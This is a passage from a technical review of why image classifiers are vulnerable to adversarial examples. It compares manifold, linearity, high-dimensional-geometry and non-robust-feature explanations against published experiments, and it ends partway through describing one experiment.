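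A steep slope at x₀ doesn't guarantee a change of sign, because units may switch on or off along the way. Theorem 5.1 deals with this under an extra condition, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). Take a point with N(x₀) > 0, and let k₋ be the number of active units whose output weight is negative. The perturbation is

z = α · ( Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0 ), with α = 8√m · d · N(x₀) / (ℓk₋).

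With probability at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), N(x₀ + z) has the opposite sign from N(x₀), and

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k₋) · √(d/ℓ).

When z is added to the input of a unit with a negative output weight, the unit's own vector contributes α‖ŵᵢ‖², which is about αℓ/d. The other m − 1 vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, so together they add or subtract only about α√(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is large enough compared with m, the unit's own contribution is larger. So z raises the input of every unit that pushes the output down and doesn't raise the input of any unit that pushes it up. The active negative units alone then lower the output by at least 2N(x₀), which takes it to −N(x₀) or below. The proof would not work for a step along the gradient, which includes only the active units, because an inactive unit might switch on and raise the output.

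The same direction of z works for every point on P that the network labels positive, and the opposite direction works for every point it labels negative. Within each group, only the distance varies from point to point.

Theorem 5.1 hardly applies to networks of realistic size, however. With 3,072 inputs, its condition allows at most eight hidden units, because ten would require a codimension of about 3,640, more than the number of inputs. Even with ImageNet's 150,528 inputs, the limit is around 200 units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the gradient doesn't need it.

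The constants are also loose. With eight units, a quarter of them active and negative, and an output of 1, the theorem allows the perturbation for CIFAR-10 to be as long as 47, while an input with entries of size 1 has length 55. A rough estimate that assumes half the units are active and ignores switching gives about 2. Melamed and colleagues argue that the perturbation is much smaller than the input because training nearly stops once the outputs of the hardest examples reach about log²(d), while the input's length grows like √d. But for d = 3,072 these are 64 and 55, so the argument applies only when d is much larger. The theorem shows how the distance scales, but experiments are needed to show that it is small in practice.

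### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Starting with smaller weights reduces the vulnerability caused by untrained weights. In the linear case, dividing all the starting weights by ten reduces the length of the untrained part to 0.095, so an attacker has to move the input by 10.5, which is more than the input's own length. Melamed and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for their network. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient perpendicular to P is very likely at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing the starting variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) lowers this bound to 1/√d or less, so changing the output by 1 takes a perturbation about as long as the input.

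The other remedy is L2 regularisation (weight decay), which penalises large weights by adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. This penalty is the only source of gradient for the perpendicular part, so each training step of size η multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values in one of Melamed and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps.

In their smallest experiment, they trained both layers of a network with 100 hidden units on seven points that lay on a diagonal line in the plane. With ordinary starting weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. When they divided the starting weights by three, or used weight decay, the boundary moved much farther from the points. A five-layer network showed the same pattern.

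A larger experiment tests the mechanism more directly. The experimenters trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits flattened onto their 32 leading principal components, varying only the starting size of the first layer's weights. They then attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent, either within the 32-dimensional surface, perpendicular to it, or without restriction. Smaller starting weights made the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the surface, as we would expect if untrained weights cause the perpendicular weakness. But the digits lay exactly on a flat surface only because the experimenters had flattened them, so the result does not show how much of the weakness of ordinary image networks has this cause.

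Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended the result on weight decay to networks with many layers but no ReLU units. Their networks reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements instead of classifying inputs. They proved that, under training with weight decay, the reconstruction error first falls quickly. Then the part of the weights acting off the data surface shrinks, while the error may rise slightly. The whole process takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. In their simulations with five layers, networks trained without weight decay remained sensitive to random noise in the measurements. ReLU networks behaved the same way, though the proof doesn't cover them.

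Small starting weights slow the training of deep networks. He and colleagues showed that a deep linear network whose combined weights start at a distance ε from zero takes time at least on the order of ε^(2/L − 1) to move away, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, starting ten times closer to zero makes this minimum about six times longer.

### Whether longer training removes the weakness

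Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that Melamed's effect comes from finite training and large starting weights, and would vanish if training ran to convergence. The logistic loss, which Melamed also used, never quite reaches zero, so the trained weights keep growing. The untrained part stays the same size and becomes a negligible share of the total.

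The linear case partly supports this objection. If the output at the data point grows from 1 to 10, the attacker has to move the input by 10.5 instead of 1.05. But the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of output, so each unit takes about 2.7 times as long to gain in training as the one before. Going from 5 to 10 therefore takes roughly 150 times as long as getting to 5. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights matter in practice, because training is always finite, but do not think these weights are the main cause.

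In Haldar and colleagues' model, the data fall into clusters, each with a small random shift off the shared surface. The shifts help to identify the cluster and hence its label, so training puts weight on them. Haldar and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained to convergence on such data is very likely to be vulnerable off the manifold, whatever its starting weights, and that the required L-infinity perturbation shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly. This is consistent with Melamed's experiments, because Melamed's data contain nothing off the surface to learn. It suggests that the two remedies work much better against weights that play no part in fitting the data than against weights that do.

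### Directions in which the data vary a little

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. The 216 leading directions of CIFAR-10 cover 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%. On a curved manifold, a direction that leads off the manifold at one image may also run along it at another, in which case the data do train the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

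For linear models, Advani and Saxe worked out what happens when the data vary only slightly in some directions. Apart from the effect of noise in the targets, the error of the weight in direction i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt/τ), where λᵢ measures how much the data vary in that direction, t is the training time and τ is a constant. In CIFAR-10, the 216 leading directions have, on average, about 250 times the variance of the remaining ones. By the time a linear model has reduced its error in an average leading direction by a factor of 150, its error in an average remaining direction has fallen by only about 2%. If engineers stop training at that point, the weights have barely changed in most directions, even though the data are not strictly constant in any of them.

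More training doesn't always fix this. He et al. considered data with a little random noise, of standard deviation σ, off the surface. The off-surface weights then converge to a definite value, but this takes time proportional to 1/σ². The final weights can be as large as C/(σ√n), where n is the number of training examples and C depends on the data and the target function. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this limit is C. With far fewer examples, the final weights can be larger than the random initial ones, because training fits chance correlations between the noise and the targets. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to keep the off-surface slope small.

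In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) propose slow learning as the main explanation. They start from the finding that reducing the data to their leading principal components makes networks less robust than the frozen-weights account would suggest. A network that receives only those components can't react to anything else, so any remaining weakness must have another source. They suggest that some features vary little but still matter for the label. Wing length, for example, varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires checking for a beak. Gradient descent learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly, so the loss may already be small while the decision boundary still passes close to many examples. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, they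 proved that the slow direction takes longer to learn by a factor equal to the ratio of the variances.

In their experiments, they kept training image networks on unperturbed pictures long after the loss had nearly reached zero, and robust accuracy kept rising while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 passes through the data, robust accuracy reached about 60% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, where ordinary training normally gives 0%. The reported robust accuracies may be too high because they were measured with projected gradient descent, which uses the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. A network trained for so long can give probabilities so close to 1 that this gradient rounds to zero, and the attack can then miss adversarial examples that are nearby. The gain disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, a common type of layer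 that rescales the signals inside a network.

### Networks that classify images

In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for the first layer's weights is still a combination of inputs, so plain gradient descent freezes the perpendicular part of those weights too. Melamed's proof does not extend to deeper networks because it lacks control over the later layers, which training may adjust to amplify or dampen the frozen part. Convolutional networks are a harder case because they apply the same weights to every patch of an image, so a weight can be trained on one part of the image even if the pixels in another part never change.

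An informal experiment shows what frozen weights might look like. In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, Skycak trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and drew the input patterns that would most excite individual units. The patterns still looked like random noise, even though the network classified digits properly. When he instead averaged the real digits, weighting each by how strongly it excited a unit, the pictures made sense. This fits the mechanism, but comparing the weights with their starting values would be a stronger test.

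Haldar, Xing and Song tested the role of constant inputs by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. Convolutional networks trained on the padded digits failed under smaller L2 perturbations, and the perturbation size needed to fool them levelled off as the border grew, much as in the linear case. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the data rose only from about 29 to 31, but the networks became more vulnerable at higher resolution. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the attacks had a fixed L-infinity limit, which permits an L2 perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64.

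Weights that stay at their random starting values cannot easily explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If two linear classifiers have 1,000 inputs and independent starting weights, the perturbation that flips the first one's answer typically changes the second's output about 1/30 as much as the first's, no more than random noise of the same length would. But in Szegedy's experiment, perturbations made for one network caused far more errors in another than random noise of the same size. The networks started from different random weights, so they must have acquired some of the same sensitivities during training.

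## Off-manifold directions that training uses to separate the classes

Training can make a network newly sensitive to a direction only if the training data vary in that direction, but a little variation is enough. Suppose one class of images has slightly higher values than another in a direction where all images are otherwise nearly the same. A network can lower its loss by putting a large weight on that direction. It will then classify the training images correctly, but an attacker can change its answer by altering an image slightly along that direction. This version of the manifold explanation holds that training uses off-manifold directions to separate the classes, where "off-manifold" includes directions in which real images vary very little.

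### Boundary tilting

A simple linear classifier for two classes averages the images in each class and places a flat boundary halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line that joins them. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) used this boundary as a reference and studied classifiers whose boundaries tilt away from it. If each class average lies 1 unit from the reference boundary, its distance from a boundary tilted by an angle θ is cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81° and 0.017 at 89°.

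Such a tilt may hardly affect accuracy. For normally distributed data with variance v along the line between the averages and variance v_z in the direction of the tilt, the share of data points that end up on the other side of the boundary is

(1/π) · arctan( √(v_z / v) · tan θ ).

If v_z is a millionth of v, a tilt of 81° changes the labels of 0.2% of the points, and a tilt of 89° changes 1.8%. If v_z is zero, no labels change at any angle below 90°. A boundary can therefore run almost parallel to the data, very close to nearly every image, and still classify almost all of them correctly.

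Tanay and Griffin showed that overfitting can cause this. They made artificial images whose left half was random pixels and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. Then they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary is placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its classifications didn't depend on the left half, and changing them required visibly changing the shade of the right half. Next they replaced 5% of the images with purely random ones, which no rule can classify better than chance. Without regularisation, the machine still classified every training image correctly, because its boundary tilted by about 87° into directions that happened to separate the random images. Barely perceptible perturbations now changed its classifications. With suitable regularisation, the boundary tilted by only about 3°, and the machine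 misclassified some of the random images.

They found the same pattern when they trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. As they weakened the regularisation, the tilt grew from about 4° to 83°. Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. At the weakest levels, the machine fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and low-variance directions began to dominate its weights. It never tilted along directions with no variance, because these cannot help fit the training data. A support vector machine has no random starting weights that training could leave unchanged, so such weights cannot explain these results.

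Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear equivalent of tilting, but their evidence was indirect, mainly that the perturbations look similar. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay accepts that the simple picture does not apply to modern deep networks, whose boundaries are highly convoluted. Penalising large weights, the remedy for tilting, may not work for them either. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that all the principal components had equal variance, a regularised machine misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but perturbations with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answers. The penalty worked only when the weights applied directly to pixels, and most weights in a deep network apply to the outputs of earlier layers.

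### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, proposes a picture of the decision boundaries that deep networks learn. Shamir and colleagues trained a network on red and blue examples clustered in a chessboard pattern on a flat horizontal sheet, the data manifold, halfway up a cube. The resulting boundary was nearly horizontal, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. It stayed close to the whole sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones.

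They divide training into two phases:

1. **Clinging**, which is usually fast. Where the initial boundary passes above the sheet, the network labels everything on the sheet blue. The red examples there produce a large loss, so training lowers the boundary towards them. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, the blue examples raise it. Both corrections bring the boundary closer to the sheet.
2. **Dimpling**, which is usually slower. Further small corrections move the boundary to the correct side of each cluster and leave shallow dimples in it.

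A simple formula shows why the gradient should then point off the manifold. Near the sheet, let the output be

f(x, z) = s · (z − g(x)),

where x is a position on the sheet, z is the height above it, g(x) is the height of the boundary at x, and s is how fast the output rises with height. On the sheet z is 0, so the output is −s·g(x). If a confident answer needs an output of 5 in either direction, each dimple must be 5/s deep, which is 0.5 when s is 10 and 0.05 when s is 100. Suppose a red and a blue cluster lie 1 unit apart. The output changes by 10 between them, so with s = 100 it changes ten times faster off the sheet than along it. An attacker has to move an example 0.05 off the sheet or 0.5 along it.

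This explains why adversarial perturbations are small. Shamir and colleagues also use it to explain why a perturbation that makes a network label a cat as guacamole doesn't look like guacamole. The perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the direction that leads to real pictures of guacamole. A typical unit vector perpendicular to that direction is spread over all the pixels, with entries of about 1/√n for n inputs (0.018 for CIFAR-10). They attribute some of the noisy look to the attack. Attacks under an L-infinity limit change background pixels as much as pixels on the object, while L2 perturbations follow the object's outline more closely.

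The model is less convincing about why the slope s should be large. Shamir and colleagues argue that a steep slope makes training easier, because the boundary then needs to bend only gently. But the loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples. On a flat sheet, a slope of 10 with dimples 0.5 deep gives the same loss as a slope of 100 with dimples 0.05 deep, so the loss does not favour the steeper slope.

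Their simulations don't settle this. They trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on a line in a square and on a sheet in a cube. Both phases were clearly visible, and the final gradients were nearly perpendicular to the data. But the data were perfectly flat, so the steep slopes could have come from the random starting weights or been a by-product of adjusting the outputs on the sheet. Training can gain from the extra dimension only if the sheet has some thickness, just as Tanay and Griffin's machines needed some variance.

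The cube is also a simplification because it has only one direction off the sheet, while photographs have thousands. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched from 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to those already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly, and the boundary mostly stayed close in random directions between these 50 as well. Flat boundaries could not produce this, because with ten classes at most nine of them can surround an image, and each can supply only one of the perpendicular directions. The boundary must therefore curve around the image in many dimensions, which a single gently dimpled sheet does not capture.

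### Distance to the boundary during training

If clinging happens in real image networks, the boundary should start far from the images and approach them early in training. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 network during training. The distance fell rapidly over the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further.

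However, they also note that the distance was already quite small before training, because a random boundary in a high-dimensional space tends to pass close to the data. For example, before the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 inputs is trained, its output at a data point is typically about 0.3 in size and its weight vector has a length of about 1, so the boundary passes about 0.3 from a data point whose own length is 10. Training until the output is 1 moves the boundary away, to a distance of about 1. When a boundary starts this close to the data, its moving closer during training is weak evidence that it clings to the data.

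Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a more detailed test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear one and steps to the nearest boundary of the approximation. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch, then fell, sharply over the next few epochs and more slowly for the rest of training.

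The early fall resembles Shamir's result, but the jump before it doesn't fit a boundary that begins far away and moves in. The continued fall differs from Shamir's long flat phase. Mickisch and colleagues conclude that training brings the boundary closer to the images, at least in some directions, while accuracy improves. Overfitting is less likely to be the main cause because the distance fell at times when test error was falling too, and was about the same for training and test images. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted machines, by contrast, did worse on new digits as their boundaries tilted further.

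### Classes that overlap on the manifold

Off-manifold directions help training separate the classes if the classes overlap along the manifold. In Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects, wing length separates most of the animals, but separating the rest also requires checking for a beak.

Suppose 1% of the animals have wing lengths that are equally common among birds and insects. For these animals, a network that uses only wing length can do no better than assign each label a probability of one half, which gives a loss of about 0.69 per animal. It can therefore reduce its average loss to about 0.007 and its error rate to 0.5% without learning anything about beaks. Haldar and colleagues proved that their linear models quickly reach a threshold of this kind. To go below it, the models must learn the low-variance feature. If the standard deviation of the beak feature is a tenth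 of that of wing length, the ratio of the variances is 100, so the beak feature takes about 100 times as long to learn. If the classes do not overlap along the manifold, the model can separate them without learning the low-variance feature.

Unlike tilting and dimpling, this explanation attributes the vulnerability to incomplete training. Haldar's networks have not yet learned to use the low-variance directions properly, whereas Tanay and Griffin's overfitted classifiers put too much weight on them. Longer training should therefore help, and Haldar and colleagues expect the gain to come sooner with an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions where the loss curves only slightly. With such an optimiser, ordinary training on MNIST gave a robust accuracy of about 80% at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry's group had reported. But larger steps help only if the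 classes are far enough apart in the low-variance directions. If the gap is smaller than the attacker's limit, even a fully trained network will be vulnerable.

Haldar's results conflict with those of Mickisch and colleagues, who found that distances to the boundary shrink as training continues, including on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training length may explain part of the difference, because Haldar's networks trained for 1,000 epochs on these datasets and Mickisch's main results cover 40. However, Mickisch and colleagues say that their findings still hold with longer training. Projected gradient descent may also have missed adversarial examples in Haldar's networks because the gradient of the loss had almost vanished. Attacking Haldar's networks with a method that uses the raw class scores would help decide between these explanations.

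### How the gradient turns during training

Distances alone don't show whether the boundary is close along the manifold or off it. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the direction of the gradient instead. They used a generative network with ten inputs to make handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels, so the digits lie on a known ten-dimensional surface in 1,024-dimensional space. For each digit, they took the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels and divided the length of its component along the surface by the length of the whole gradient. A random vector would give a ratio of about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

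Before training, the networks scored no better than random. The score rose rapidly in the early steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. A normally trained network ended with an average score of 0.31. Squaring this gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the manifold, about 10%, compared with 1% for a random vector. The gradient is therefore more aligned with the manifold than a random vector is, but still points mostly away from it.

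The early rise is hard to reconcile with the dimpled manifold model. After clinging, the boundary should run nearly parallel to the manifold, so the gradient should already point away from the manifold. Bordt and colleagues found that it turned toward the manifold instead. They also trained networks on random labels and showed that networks learn some properties of the manifold without help from the labels. This fits Shamir's idea that the early phase depends on the images and the later one on the labels, even though the gradient turns the opposite way from what the model predicts.

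The later decline fits the idea that training uses off-manifold directions. If the off-manifold part of the gradient came only from untrained weights, it should stay about the same while the on-manifold part grew, so the score should rise and stay high. But the decline could have other causes. The digits lie on a curved surface, so a change in the weights that helps along the surface at one digit can create a slope off the surface at another. Bordt and colleagues also trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Its steps can change the weights in directions perpendicular to the data even when the data lie on a flat surface.

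An off-manifold gradient is not necessarily a fault. Bordt and colleagues prove this with data on a curve that runs parallel to one coordinate, x₁, for about half its length and perpendicular to x₁ for the rest. The correct label is the sign of x₁. The classifier with the widest margin uses only x₁ and follows this rule exactly. Its gradient always points along x₁, so it is parallel to the curve at nearly half the points and perpendicular to the curve at nearly half.

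### What adversarial training does to the boundary

These explanations also differ on how adversarial training works. Shamir and colleagues think it mainly deepens the dimples. If each adversarial example lies a distance 2ε off the manifold and keeps its original label, the boundary there has to move about 2ε farther away. It must then bend more sharply between neighbouring clusters of different classes, which would explain why adversarial training is harder and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture instead that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training surrounds every image with perturbed copies, which increases the variance in those directions and so speeds up learning there.

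Bordt's adversarially trained networks scored 0.68 on average, more than twice the score of the normally trained ones, and the late decline did not occur. This fits Kim's conjecture, but Shamir and colleagues also expect the gradient to turn towards the manifold as the dimples deepen. Curvature distinguishes the two explanations better, because deeper dimples need sharper bends and removing a tilt does not. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and at points between pairs of test images. This is evidence against deeper dimples, at least for the CIFAR-10 networks they measured.

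### Telling these explanations apart from untrained weights

The explanations make different predictions about what should change the weakness and whether networks should share it:

| Source of the weakness | With smaller starting weights | With much longer training | In networks trained on different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Shrinks | Shrinks very slowly | Not shared |
| Tilting through overfitting | Little effect | Grows | Mostly not shared |
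| Slow learning of low-variance features | Little effect | Shrinks | Shared |

The earlier experiments with smaller starting weights suggest that both untrained and trained weights can cause the weakness. It is unclear which matter more in ordinary image networks, and the evidence on longer training is mixed.

A more direct test would compare the off-manifold part of a network's gradient before and after training on ordinary photographs. If this part comes from untrained weights, its direction should depend mostly on the random starting weights. If training uses off-manifold directions to separate the classes, this part should point in similar directions after training, even in networks with different starting weights. The test should compare directions rather than lengths, because training the later layers can amplify the effect of untrained weights.

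The transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks provides some evidence of this kind. Transfer is easier to understand if the classes differ in some low-variance directions, so that networks trained on separate images learn to use the same differences. An adversarial perturbation would then reverse a pattern that helps predict the label but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, and hope that the common shape of the data manifold will help to explain it. The shape alone doesn't seem enough, because with thousands of off-manifold directions, two networks' boundaries could both lie close to an image but in different directions. Overfitting is not a good explanation either, since Szegedy's two networks had no training images in common and would have fitted different chance patterns.

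## Explanations that do not rest on the manifold

Some explanations of adversarial examples do not involve a data manifold. The oldest assumes only that a model adds up many inputs.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from n inputs. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). The score then shifts by

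ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000 inputs, although no single input has changed by more than 0.01. With random signs, the shift for 10,000 inputs would typically be only about 0.1.

Goodfellow's group trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the digits before the attack and 99% with ε = 0.25. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. With the same ε, a nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Engineers build networks from nearly linear units such as ReLUs because these are easier to train. If networks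 are nearly linear, a single step computed from a linear approximation should fool them, and it usually does.

The argument accounts for the shift in the score but not for the size of the score itself. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how far the input is from the decision boundary, so a small fixed ε may not change the classification. For a linear classifier, the smallest sufficient ε is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

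Suppose a classifier has to tell dark images, with every pixel at 0.25, from light ones, with every pixel at 0.75. Each image has 10,000 pixels. A linear classifier can do this by averaging the pixels and subtracting 0.5. The absolute values of its weights add up to 1 however many pixels there are, so an attacker must change every pixel by 0.25 to reach the decision boundary. Now add 0.01 to half of the weights and subtract 0.01 from the other half. These adjustments cancel on every evenly shaded image, so the scores and the loss stay the same. But the absolute values of the weights now add up to 100, so changing each pixel by 0.0025 is enough. Both classifiers are linear, but only the second is fragile. Linearity explains how many small changes can add up, but not why training would leave a network with weights that have little effect on real images but a large effect under attack.

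*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account on ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. If the account were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the region changed more often along the attack direction than along random directions. This refutes the strict version, but a weaker version remains possible because the slope may change only slightly from one region to the next, and the single-step attack needs only a roughly constant slope.

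### High dimension as such

A more ambitious argument derives adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space, whatever the classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take any region that covers at least half of the surface. The share of the surface within a distance ε of that region is at least

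1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 99.6%. In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to every large set, which mathematicians call concentration of measure.

Now take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere. The other classes together cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within ε of a point that the classifier assigns to another class. Points of the chosen class can escape only if they crowd into the tiny remainder. The same reasoning works for images in a cube, where each pixel value is between 0 and 1. A random image of class c is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

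1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest probability density of the class. (The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which later authors corrected.) If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and more than 99% of them would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Better training could not help, since the theorem covers every classifier.

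The theorem also covers the intended rule, which is a reason to doubt that its assumptions hold for photographs. If they did, nearly every picture of a cat would be a tiny step from a picture that people would rightly label as something else. The assumption most likely to fail is that U is moderate. Suppose a class occupies a part of the cube with the same volume as a cube half as wide. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound is uninformative until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random pixels. If the images lie exactly on a thin surface, U is infinite. Shafahi's group replied that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the surface, and the theorem can then be applied to the noisy images. However, the density of the thickened data may still be enormous.

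Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions alone does not cause the problem. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every classifier becomes exactly b times larger, but so does the L2 norm of the image, so the enlarged digits are no harder to defend. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the larger digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theory, tolerating about twice the perturbation each time the side of the image doubled. CIFAR-10 photographs were far more vulnerable than digits enlarged to nearly the same input dimension. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

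### The 2026 experiments on input dimension

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike photographs taken at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore shrank large pictures instead, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators. For each collection and resolution, they combined four network designs with four treatments, which were ordinary training, adversarial training, and two kinds of preprocessing meant to remove perturbations, giving 192 networks in total.

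They first checked the assumption about density by estimating the volume of a box just large enough to hold the images of one class. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), so a positive λ that doesn't fall with n means the volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. The cube theorem then gives no information unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds λ/π. Even for λ = 0.80, this threshold is about 0.25, equivalent to shifting every value by half its range. The estimates are rough because the experimenters had to create most of the images by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals, but the gap is too large for moderate errors to close.

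They then attacked each network, stopping as soon as its answer changed, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, along with the corresponding L2 length.

| Pictures | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
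|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel fell by a factor of between 6 and 23, so the perturbations became harder to see. Their total length still grew, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If the extra pixels had made no difference to robustness, as in Shafahi's theorem about enlarged digits, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25, the same as the side of the picture. This comparison is better evidence than the earlier one between dogs and churches because it doesn't depend on a fixed L-infinity limit.

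One of the four designs suggests that part of the effect comes from the attacker having more pixels to change, and not from the network's size. This design first resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its main network always had the same number of inputs. It too became easier to fool with each increase in the original resolution.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also made attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class. For the seeds, the mean squared change these needed was on average 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels, and 2.3 times as large at 400, as in attacks where any wrong answer counted. The factor also fell as resolution rose for food, but not consistently for the AI-generated pictures. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the trend with resolution. Their volume estimates rule out the existing theorems as the explanation.

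Geometry may still explain why networks are fragile before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks of any width and any fixed depth have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality like the one for the sphere, but applied to rotations. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so it doesn't explain why training preserves this weakness or creates a new one.

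### Predictive features that people don't see

Perhaps networks respond to tiny patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive.
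- A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image, within the permitted limit, to make y·f as low as possible.
- A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can make the average negative.

Suppose a quantity in the image always equals 0.01y. Multiplying it by 100 gives a feature that predicts every label correctly, so its average is 1. An attacker who can shift the quantity by 0.02 can turn 0.01y into −0.01y, which changes the average to −1. If another quantity always equals 0.5y, doubling it also gives a feature with an average of 1, but the same shift reduces that average only to 0.96. Both features predict perfectly on unperturbed images, so ordinary training has no basis for favouring the one that people can see.

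Ilyas's group tested whether real images contain useful features of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
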